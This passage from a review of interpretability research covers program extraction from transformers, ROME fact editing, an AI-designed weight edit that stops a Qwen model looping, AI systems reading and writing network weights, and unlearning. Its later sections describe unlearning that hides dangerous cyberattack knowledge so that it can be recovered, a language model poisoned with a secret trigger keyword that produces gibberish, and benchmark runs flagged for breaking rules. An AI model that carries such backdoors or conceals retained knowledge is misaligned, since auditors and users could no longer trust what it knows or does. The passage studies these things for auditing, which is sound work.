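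However, when Huang and colleagues restored layer normalisation and pruned again, most of these models still needed a large share of their connections. A related dialect, C-RASP, provably cannot express one of the five languages, so the failure on that language was expected. The five failures may well have different causes.

Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss a short program, but say this appears to be uncommon. The method failed on five of the 14 models, and if most of those five do contain a short program, such misses are not uncommon. We could measure how often the method misses a program by running it on models whose programs are known. Tracr can supply such models, but they have no layer normalisation, so they would not test the step where these failures occurred.

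### Training a transformer to be extractable

The Discrete Transformer, presented in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), avoids many of these difficulties by changing the architecture before training. It follows *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), which introduced the approach of training a modified transformer with ordinary gradient-based methods and then converting it automatically into a program.

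In the Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate variables, each a single number. New results go at the end of the list instead of being added to existing values, so variables can't overlap. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. A feed-forward unit usually reads just two variables. Early in training, heads and units can read from a blend of sources, which gradually narrows until each reads from a single source.

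To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues then test whether each attention head follows one of two patterns: always reading from a fixed distance back, or reading the largest or smallest recent value. For each feed-forward unit, they record inputs and outputs and use a search program to find a formula that fits. They join these pieces into Python code.

In one task, the model must output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If c is the current bit and p the previous one, the extracted code computes

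v = 3.57·(p − 0.41)·(c − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56·v + 0.17·c + 0.17·p

after we merge two heads that both fetch p. Multiplied out and rounded, this is c + p − 2cp. It gives 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when they differ, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. The raw code was already a correct program, but a reader would hardly recognise the rule before simplifying it.

On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, 20 of the programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer had an accuracy of 100% (to the nearest percent). MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, reached that accuracy on 21. The Discrete Transformer's worst result was 2%, on a physics task. It also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot handle.

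The architecture affects which program the model learns. To find the larger of two neighbouring numbers, the model normally used arithmetic in its feed-forward units. When Zhang and colleagues removed those units, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. A program extracted from a Discrete Transformer therefore describes that model, but may not describe how an ordinary transformer does the same task. As with weight-sparse models, the method works for an auditor only if the developer is willing to deploy the special model. Zhang and colleagues say that the design gives up some expressive power, and that some computations may need more layers as the input gets longer.

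*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that AI agents have also translated a game-playing network's weights into Python. However, an AI model had set those weights to carry out a strategy, rather than training the network, so it was closer to a compiled program than to an ordinary trained network.

### What stands in the way for language models

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The exact translation of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have more than 10^26 lines by Huang and colleagues' formula, even without splitting the feed-forward functions. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all those lines, but it helps only if a small part of the program can reproduce the model's behaviour.

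The tables would also be much harder to read. They are manageable in these experiments because the models' vocabularies have at most about 150 symbols. GPT-2's has about 50,000 tokens, so a single table comparing tokens with tokens would have about 2.5 billion entries. The method also assumes that the model learns a separate list of numbers for each position, as GPT-2 does, but most newer language models represent position differently.

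A more basic problem is that there may be no short program that does what a language model does. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, or in any other programming language. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data includes so much grammar and factual knowledge. A program containing all of this would be very long, even if each line were clear.

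Huang and colleagues think it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence for this, since they do the same thing as the extracted copying program. But to extract such a program, researchers would have to separate it from everything else the model does and choose the inputs on which the program must match the model. Random lists are an obvious choice for a model that only sorts numbers, but there is no equally natural test set for one skill within a language model. Huang and colleagues leave this for future work.

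## What does a successful edit show?

Language models are too large for anyone to translate into a complete program, so researchers usually test claims about single parts. They decide what a part does, change it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A successful edit doesn't prove that they understood the part, because different edits can have the same effect. Suppose a network should return x but computes (x + 5) − 2. We can correct it by changing either the 5 to 2 or the −2 to −5, so we can't infer from a successful correction which constant was wrong.

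### Writing one fact into a model

The best-known method for editing facts is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first used a procedure called causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored activations from a run without noise, a few at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

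The last step of a feed-forward block multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix W. ROME treats W as a key-value store. The activations k are the key, which here identifies the Space Needle, and W·k is the value, the information that the block adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method needs a new value v* for the key k*. It finds v* by gradient descent, searching for a block output that makes the model say "Paris". It then replaces W with

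W′ = W + (v* − W·k*) · (C⁻¹·k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ·C⁻¹·k*)

where C is the average of k·kᵀ over ordinary text. If we multiply W′ by k*, the fraction cancels and the result is exactly v*. Any other key k also moves in the direction v* − W·k*, but by a different amount. For example, let C be the identity matrix, so that it has no effect, and let k* = (1, 0). The key (0, 1) then keeps its old value, while (0.5, 1) moves half as far as k* does. In a real model, C⁻¹ steers the change away from keys that are common in ordinary text. The correction is a single column times a single row, which is what "rank one" means.

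Meng and colleagues also checked that the new fact survived rephrasing and that the edit didn't change the model's answers about similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle. They took ROME's success as support for the idea that the middle blocks store facts. However, the search for v* only has to find a block output that produces the new answer. It could succeed at a block that never stored the old answer, as long as v* outweighs the other layers' contributions.

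### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to each layer for many facts and how well an edit at that layer worked. They found almost no relationship between the two. The choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact, and tracing helped somewhat in only one of them.

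This does not make causal tracing wrong, because causal tracing measures which activations carry a fact during one run, whereas an edit needs a place where changing the weights can override the answer. A transformer may have many such places, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are spread over many neurons also fits this, since a rank-one edit can outweigh a fact it could not remove.

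Later evidence on localisation is mixed. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at randomly chosen places in a model, and in one case these edits worked as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to localisation. Edits to the components that look facts up held up better when the question's format changed than edits to the components causal tracing would pick, and they made the old facts harder to teach the model again. So location may matter more for an edit's robustness than for whether it works on the original prompt.

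### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

The same question came up in November 2026 about an edit that an AI system designed. For *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

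The model was known to get stuck often in "thinking" mode, repeating the same few lines of the reasoning it writes before answering. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. In a replication, *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) found that every answer the unedited model finished was correct, so its score depended almost entirely on how often it finished.

Astra found the fault by working in a Python session with the weights loaded, where it could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts, not by reading columns of numbers. The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible issue, according to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the MIT post presents this experiment alongside others in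 which Astra saw only raw weights, as if they all used the same technique.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the released logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran the model on all eight texts, averaged the residual stream separately over the looping and productive ones, and took the difference between the two averages. The "loop direction" u is this difference scaled to length 1.

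Each neuron j in a feed-forward block adds a fixed list of numbers w_j to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Astra changed these lists in layers 15 and 19:

w_j′ = w_j − α·(u·w_j)·u

At α = 1, the neuron no longer writes anything along u. At α = 6, a neuron that used to write +1 along u writes −5 instead. Like ROME's correction, the change to each layer's matrix has rank one. Astra chose α and the neurons by trial and error on practice problems:

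| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Astra kept the last edit. Each neuron writes 1,024 numbers, so 64 neurons in two layers make 131,072 weights.

The edit with α = 1 is better evidence about the cause of the loops than the α = 6 edit Astra kept. It only removes the two layers' output along u, and accuracy rose much more than with a random direction, so that output probably contributes to the loops. With α = 6, the layers write in the opposite direction, which could stop the loops even if most of the original output along u came from somewhere else.

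### Did the model get better at mathematics?

Takehi and colleagues say in the body of their post that stopping loops lets the model finish answers it could already work out. They also ran a fair control with Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Astra's edits raised Gemma's score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. But the post opens with the jump from 7.9% to 48.1%, and much of the coverage presented that jump as a sixfold improvement in mathematics.

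The apparent gain depends on how the model is run. Qwen ships it with thinking turned off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports a re-run with the recommended settings for that mode, in which the unedited model scored 44.0–51.7%, depending on how answers were counted. Only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the token limit, compared with about 1,860 in the MIT setup. In another re-run with thinking off, the edited model scored 2.2 points lower than the original on MATH-500 and slightly lower on two other benchmarks. Kundu found that even with thinking on, raising the temperature (how randomly the model picks its next token) from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the unedited model's score from 7.8% to 19.6%.

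Takehi and colleagues reply that turning thinking off raises the starting score but does not fix the weights. That is true, but it matters little to someone who wants the model to solve problems and can turn thinking off.

The critics' results lend the diagnosis some support. If the edit works by stopping loops, it should help where the model loops and otherwise do nothing, which is roughly what happened with thinking off and with Gemma. The edit also raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%, which makes sense if loops had been spoiling those answers too.

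*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that Astra was run only once for each budget of batches. The runs with 10 and 25 batches scored 12.3% and 14.1% on MATH-500, so nobody knows how reliably Astra would find the successful edit again. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same thing. Wang and colleagues likewise classify the edit as a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. Here the strength of the push depends on how active the edited neurons are.

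### Other edits that fix the same fault

Kundu gave the same model to Claude Opus 5.5, with the same benchmarks, sampling settings and budgets. The prompt did not mention looping or Astra's solution. Claude's edits raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 batches, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. All the edits acted near the output, and none removed an internal loop direction.

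In the 50-batch run, Claude multiplied the weights of the final normalisation by 0.68, which shrinks the scores of all possible next tokens, much like raising the temperature. It also lowered the scores of four variants of "Wait", the word that began most loops, and raised the score of the marker that ends the thinking. This changed 6,144 weights. When Kundu tested the normalisation change alone, the model scored only 20.9% on MATH-500, so the changes to single tokens account for most of the gain in mathematics. On IFEval, however, the temperature effect accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

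After the final edit, 7.1% of answers ended in a loop, but 32.7% still hit the token limit. Most of the answers that hit the limit contained long reasoning that did not repeat, so using their share to measure looping would have overstated it.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) used gradients to find a third solution. Training only the weights with the largest gradients mostly changed the connections from one nearly constant number in each of the first three layers. If a number is always about 4, raising its outgoing weight by 0.5 adds about 2 to the result for every input, so the edit acts like a constant added to the residual stream. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked just as well.

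Barry kept Astra's layers and loop direction but replaced the search for α and the neurons with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. Barry used it to look for a small change that would push looping tokens away from u and barely move productive ones.

| Edit | Where it mainly acts | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 48.1% |
| Barry, with Astra's direction | Layers 15 and 19 | 16,291 | 51.7% |
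| Claude, 50 batches | Output | 6,144 | 58.1% |
| Syed, full strength | First three layers | up to 139,750 | about 46% |

The scores come from separate evaluations, so small differences mean little. In Syed's tests, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, and the combination of it and a half-strength version of Syed's edit scored 62.2%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and Syed's 39.5%. The edits evidently don't all do the same thing inside the model.

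Claude's success undermines any claim that layers 15 and 19 are the only source of the loops, but it does not refute the narrower claim that they contribute. A loop depends on every step from the first layers to the choice of the next token, and a change at several points can break it. Claude also received summaries of the model's activations after each practice run, which Astra may not have had, so we cannot tell from this comparison which AI system is better at this task.

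Kundu's experiments on small controllers show the problem more clearly. One network, which drove the car in the MountainCar exercise, always pushed right and never got the car to the top. Claude had to repair it in a single reply without testing anything. In all five attempts, the edited network got the car to the top in at least 99.9% of episodes. Claude had diagnosed the fault correctly, but it used a textbook solution instead of repairing what the network had learned. It turned one neuron into a detector for the car's direction of motion and made the network push that way. Four of the five edits disconnected the remaining trained neurons from the output.

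### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, usually through further training. Developers often test the model on that knowledge and take a score near chance as a sign of success. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that others had trained to forget material on cyberattacks. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

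*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions given to 23 models after unlearning. When asked to choose A, B, C or D, some models were right only about 25% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probability that each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

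A right answer might sometimes rank first only because of its wording, but changes inside the models also suggest that they kept the knowledge. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought suppressed answers back to first place. With two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the model's activations in one general direction on questions about cyberattacks. Removing this shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The second result seems more convincing, because removing one direction can hardly supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the model must still have had them.

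The researchers found that the methods hide knowledge in two main ways. Some create something like a trigger, so that text about cyberattacks disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test seem to work like this. Others, including plain gradient ascent (training the model to do worse on the forbidden text), let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it near the output.

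Hiding knowledge still has some value because it stops casual users from retrieving it, but someone with the weights may be able to recover it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The nine models that did not rank most of the right answers first may have lost the knowledge, or may still contain it in a form this test does not detect.

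### Tests that say more about the mechanism

Random edits of the same size are a useful control, as in Astra's trial with a random direction, but they only rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have worked. A tougher test of the claim that a behaviour is located in one place is to compare the edit with the best one researchers can find elsewhere, as in Wang and Veitch's experiment. Such a claim about the loops in Qwen would fail this test.

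Testing an edit on rephrased prompts and new inputs shows whether it works beyond the examples used to design it. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave AI editors 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding antonyms, and had them change a small model so that it could do the task with no examples in its prompt. Edits by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.5%, almost the same as the unedited model with the examples in its prompt. Accuracy fell to 13% when the prompt used a question-and-answer wording that the editor had not seen, while the unedited model with examples still scored 89%. When the editor knew that the edit would be scored on four wordings, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%, but the typical edit changed more than 8 million weights instead of thousands.

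In another condition, Gemini 4 Argon saw the test questions without the answers and supplied its own. Every edit scored 100% on those questions. On new questions, the arithmetic edits still scored 100%, because Gemini had built circuits that calculate with digits. The edits for antonyms, capitals and translation scored 0–17% on new questions, because they stored each answer separately.

An edit can also change behavior it was not meant to change. One of those arithmetic edits raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text to 752,686. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so this is worse than guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Smaller edits are not necessarily safer. Sixteen edits by Gemini lowered accuracy on other tasks by an average of 13 points, and two of them changed only 4,478 weights.

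Researchers can also make predictions before the edit, but it matters what they predict. Kundu fixed the grading rules in advance and required a gain of at least 20 points on MATH-500, so nobody could later change what counted as success. But Claude's edit met the rule in a different way from Astra's, so the rule could not test an explanation of the loops.

Testing a prediction reveals more about mechanism if the prediction follows from one explanation and not from its rivals. Skianis and Likas found that many of their edits add a neuron that detects the prompt's format and then writes the task into the residual stream, much like a key and a value in ROME. If so, the edit should fail when the format changes, and it does. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a similar test when they swapped "np" and "pd", because they predicted a specific wrong answer and not just a loss of accuracy. For Qwen, researchers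 could reverse Astra's edit on problems that the model normally finishes. If the loop direction controls looping, pushing the model along it should start loops as well as stop them.

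## Can an AI system read a network from its weights?

When GPT-6 Astra repaired the looping Qwen model, Astra could run the model and see where it went wrong. An auditor would gain more from an AI system that could read a network without running it, because no set of tests covers every input. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra could do this with some small networks. They introduced the term "weight-space programming" for when a general-purpose language model reads or writes another network's weights directly, without gradient-based training.

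Later experiments suggest that language models can read a small network almost completely if another language model wrote it, but mostly recover what the first and last layers show if the network was trained.

### The MIT reading experiments

Takehi and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train four networks, one each for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, a road-crossing game. Each game used a 10-by-10 grid. The researchers gave Astra the 17,253 weights of one network at a time, as text, and asked which game that network played. Astra had no tools and could reply only once per network, and it named all four games correctly.

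The other reading experiments used different networks and often allowed more than raw weights. Honnibal lists what each one permitted:

| Task | Weights per network | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,253 | None | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | about 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 |
| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Python, without running the model | 3 of 3 |
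| Pick the more flattering of two Gemma models | 270 million | Python, without running the model | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 270 million | Python and limited runs | 3 of 3 |

Maier considers most of these results weak. Astra named the right language in six of six attempts, but its stated confidence was only 48–62% with three languages to choose from. Its three correct choices between two Gemma models would happen by chance one time in eight. The strongest result came from a second task on the text models, finding the attention heads that copy earlier text. In all three models, Astra's list exactly matched the heads that Takehi and colleagues had measured. Astra found them by multiplying weight matrices, a method that human researchers had already published.

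### The same test with shuffled weights

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiments in a three-day project, which they describe in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They showed each game network three times each to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and each model named the game in all 12 cases. For the image generators, Astra named the shape in 9 of 9 cases and Claude in 8 of 9.

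They then shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which changed their arrangement but not their values. Both models' performance fell to chance. Their earlier answers must therefore have depended on how the weights were arranged, rather than on hints in the prompt or general knowledge of which games researchers like to use.

The same control shows that some models are worse at reading weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 cases, but it did almost as well on shuffled weights, with 4 of 14. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights, so it does get some information from the weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got right answers on all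 three games he tried, each after 46 to 65 minutes, which was somewhat lucky given the Turing figures.

### A picture in the first layer

The main objection is that these networks are unusually easy to read. Each has five input channels, which the prompt labels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each channel has one input per grid cell, for a total of 500 inputs. Each input feeds 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer, and each of those corresponds to a known kind of object at a known place on the grid.

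Goedecke showed how little work it takes to use this. For each input, we square its 32 outgoing weights, add the squares and take the square root:

strength = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

Three lines of Python do this for the whole layer. Colouring each cell by its strength gives one map of the board per channel. The agent's map shows a bright row along the bottom in Breakout, where the paddle moves, a column in Pong, and the corridors of a maze in Pac-Man.

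The maps look like this because each training update changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input. If the agent never enters a cell, the corresponding input is always 0 and the weights on that input keep their small starting values. The first layer is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared during training, and shuffling destroys that record.

Goedecke is impressed that Astra could work this out without running code, but regards it as a feat of mental arithmetic rather than research. A related ability may explain it. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the pixel values of a picture as a plain list of numbers, without the picture's width or any hint of its subject. Astra's best guess, the jack of spades, was correct. The test used only one playing card, but it suggests that Astra can recover a two-dimensional layout from a list of numbers,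 which is most of what the game experiment requires.

The image generators have the same weakness, but in their last layer. Maier points out that this layer connects neurons directly to pixels, so its weights already resemble the shapes. Astra drew outlines, although the models produce filled shapes.

### Three games that Astra had not seen

To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, the Turing researchers trained networks on three other games with the same grid and channels. They asked Astra about each network three times, using the same prompt as before.

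One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in a three-by-three grid of holes. The agent has to walk to a mole and then hit it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the grid and named the game every time, but it described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. It also mistook the hitting action for one the agent avoids. An earlier version of the network had trained for less time and used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six, so it was reading the network rather than recalling the game's rules.

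In another game, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging the ship's bullets. Astra correctly described something that moves down past moving hazards to reach a moving target on the bottom row. It also found that "up" has no effect. But in all three runs it missed that the target fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger.

The last game was a shooter whose agent stays on the middle row and fires up or down. In one run, Astra came close to understanding it. It reasoned that if the agent never leaves its row, the strong weights for "up" and "down" must do something other than move it, and concluded with 64% confidence that "up" and "down" fire at targets. In the other two runs, it described the targets as things to catch.

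The shooter answer shows that Astra can sometimes infer a rule from the weights. In most runs, though, it recovered where things are but not what the actions do, which an auditor would usually care about more.

### Image classifiers without labels

Sources other than labelled channels can also help an AI system read a network. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers (about 125,000 each), but no information about what the images showed and, again, no tools.

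Some of Claude's arithmetic was excellent. It correctly inferred that one network had received only three training updates by examining the network's batch normalisation, a step that keeps running averages of its inputs' variances. By default, each average starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at every update. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains, and Claude saw many averages near 0.729.

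Claude was much worse at working out what the images showed. CIFAR-10 is a famous data set with ten classes, four vehicles and six animals. On a normal CIFAR-10 network, Claude noticed that the last layer's weights separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the rest, and named the data set correctly. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked just as well, and Claude found the new grouping but still used the class names from the standard order. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong, and it described cars, ships and trucks as four-legged animals.

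Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy. It correctly found a "dark green" feature that favoured one output, but it labelled that output "frog" instead of "trees" because it had mistaken the network for a CIFAR-10 model.

These results come mostly from single runs with one model, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader. The renumbering test is still a good one, because someone who had traced the vehicle features from the pixels to the outputs would not have needed the standard order.

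### Writing a network from scratch

The results for writing weights are more impressive. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the rules and source code of three games from MinAtar, a miniature version of the Atari games used in AI research, and a network with every weight set to zero. Astra had to supply all the weights in one reply, with no tools and no practice games. For comparison, the researchers trained networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, for 500 million steps.

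| Game | Astra, MIT | Astra, Turing replication | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 89 |

The PPO score for Breakout is probably too low to be a fair standard, since another group reported 679 with a carefully tuned version, though possibly under different conditions. The MIT scores also come from one written network per game. But the Turing replication confirms that Astra can write a strong Breakout network and rules out simple recall. The Turing researchers asked for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515, while its network for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them.

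Astra seems to do this by designing a program and then translating it into weights. Older models could already design the program. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program for Breakout that scored 580, but its network scored only about 31. Even Astra's networks score lower than its programs.

Most tasks that people train networks for have no such program, so the Turing researchers also asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its networks scored an average of 49.6% over three attempts. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of every digit scored 82.0%, and a trained network with the same structure as Astra's scored 96.7%. Astra's networks detected strokes, loops and patches of ink, then matched them against hand-drawn versions of each digit. They recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

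Feedback appears to help a lot. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) let Claude Fable 5.2 revise a digit classifier up to 50 times. After each attempt, Claude saw the network's accuracy on 10,000 training images and which digits it confused. In three runs, the final networks scored 88–91% on new images. The best one started at 71% with hand-drawn templates and rose to 89% when Claude rebuilt the classifier from measurements of the training images. The Turing experiment used a different model and type of network, so feedback may not account for the whole gain.

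The same pattern appeared in Go. Astra used Python to write a network with 1.5 million weights that plays on a small board. Against a trained network of the same size, Astra's network won 26–43% of games when Astra could not test it, and 70–79% when Astra could run it up to 50 times while writing it.

### Why a written network is easier to read

The Turing researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately, to translate Astra's Breakout network back into Python. Each received the weights, along with the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network, any of its layers or the game. Both finished within about six minutes. In all 49,189 game states tested, both Python programs chose the same move as the network.

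The two translations also agreed about how the network works. Two neurons track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. This account matches the design Astra described when it wrote the network, which is evidence that the translations capture the network's mechanism as well as its moves.

Claude and Astra also translated three weaker networks, including one that scored only 1 point, and reproduced all their mistakes. That matters because a reader who knew the game could have written a good Breakout program without understanding the network. When they translated Astra's network without any information about the game, their programs still gave the right output for every possible board.

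Such a translation is possible because the network uses so few of its weights and neurons. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 neurons in the first layer do anything. A network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights. The nonzero weights in Astra's network are also larger, with a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000, compared with a median of 0.08 and a maximum below 9 in the PPO network.

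Large weights turn neurons into switches. Suppose a neuron has an input that is either 0 or 1, a weight of 500 and a bias of −250. Its sum is either −250 or 250, both far from zero, so we can replace the neuron with an if-statement. With a weight of 0.08, the input would shift the sum slightly, and we would have to know all the other inputs to predict the result. Each neuron in a trained network has hundreds of inputs with small weights like this.

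A network whose weights are written directly also starts from a plan. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a network such a plan captures. An AI agent wrote small transformers for 13 tasks, such as sorting, multiplication and finding the greatest common divisor, with feedback but no training. The agent usually put a known algorithm into the weights. For the greatest common divisor, the algorithm repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) until one number is zero and the other is the answer. For example, 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6.

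Mehta and colleagues then asked Claude to describe each network in at most 200 words, and had a fresh session rebuild it from only the description and the task. The rebuilt networks all scored 100% on new examples, but the scores alone prove little because Claude could have solved these tasks without a description. The rebuilt networks also had only 1.7 times as many weights as the originals on average, while networks that Claude built without a description had about 2,000 times as many, so the descriptions evidently conveyed the particular design of each network.

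A trained network has no such plan to recover. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) makes this contrast for a network that steers a real tractor, noting that no one can explain why any single weight in the trained version has the value it does. The Turing researchers suggest testing interpretability tools on written networks, as is done with Tracr's compiled transformers, but caution that the results might not carry over to trained ones.

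### Scores across 42 tasks

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, measured these abilities more systematically, on networks from about 2,000 to 7 billion weights. An agent may analyse the weights with Python, but the software counts every run of the network and blocks or flags attempts to train it. The score for each task is

S = G · e^(−2.23·D) · (1 − 0.1·u) · (1 − 0.1·c)

where G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved (or its accuracy, for reading tasks), D is the damage to the network's other abilities, u is the size of the edit, and c is the share of the computing budget used. For example, an edit that achieves half of the possible improvement, lowers other abilities by 10 points and uses up both budgets scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32.

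| Track | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a network | 10 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Repair a network | 13 | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 tasks) | 0.19 |
| Recognise impossible edits | 5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Write a network | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Compress without data | 8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Across all 42 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.535. On the 38 tasks that both models attempted, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 and Claude 0.546. The ranking is uncertain because the agents had only one or two attempts at each task, and runs flagged for breaking the rules score zero until someone reviews them. Nobody had yet reviewed any of the flagged runs, which included 11 of Claude's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 38.

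The impossible edits are the most revealing for an auditor. Some tasks require a skill that the network has but cannot use, like the mathematics in the looping Qwen model, and others require knowledge that it never learned. An agent has to use the weights to tell which kind of task it has. The Claude models scored about 0.5, the same as guessing. They could read a small controller and write a new one, but could not tell whether a language model had learned a particular skill or fact.

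### Looking for a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues proposed auditing as a use for weight reading but did not test it on hidden attacks. The Turing researchers did, using language models with 190 million weights. They trained one model on clean text and poisoned another so that a secret keyword in the prompt would make it produce gibberish. Astra had to identify which of the two was poisoned. It could read the weight files but not run code.

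When the poison was in the training text from the start, Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs. When the poison came in extra training at the end, it chose correctly in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. In the first case, Astra pointed each time to a few special tokens that almost never occur in ordinary text. Their input-layer weights had changed in the poisoned model but still had their random starting values in the clean one. The game networks gave the same kind of clue, since the weights of an input that never occurs don't change.

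Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they more likely came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra usually concluded that the model had been trained to stop early, which was also wrong.

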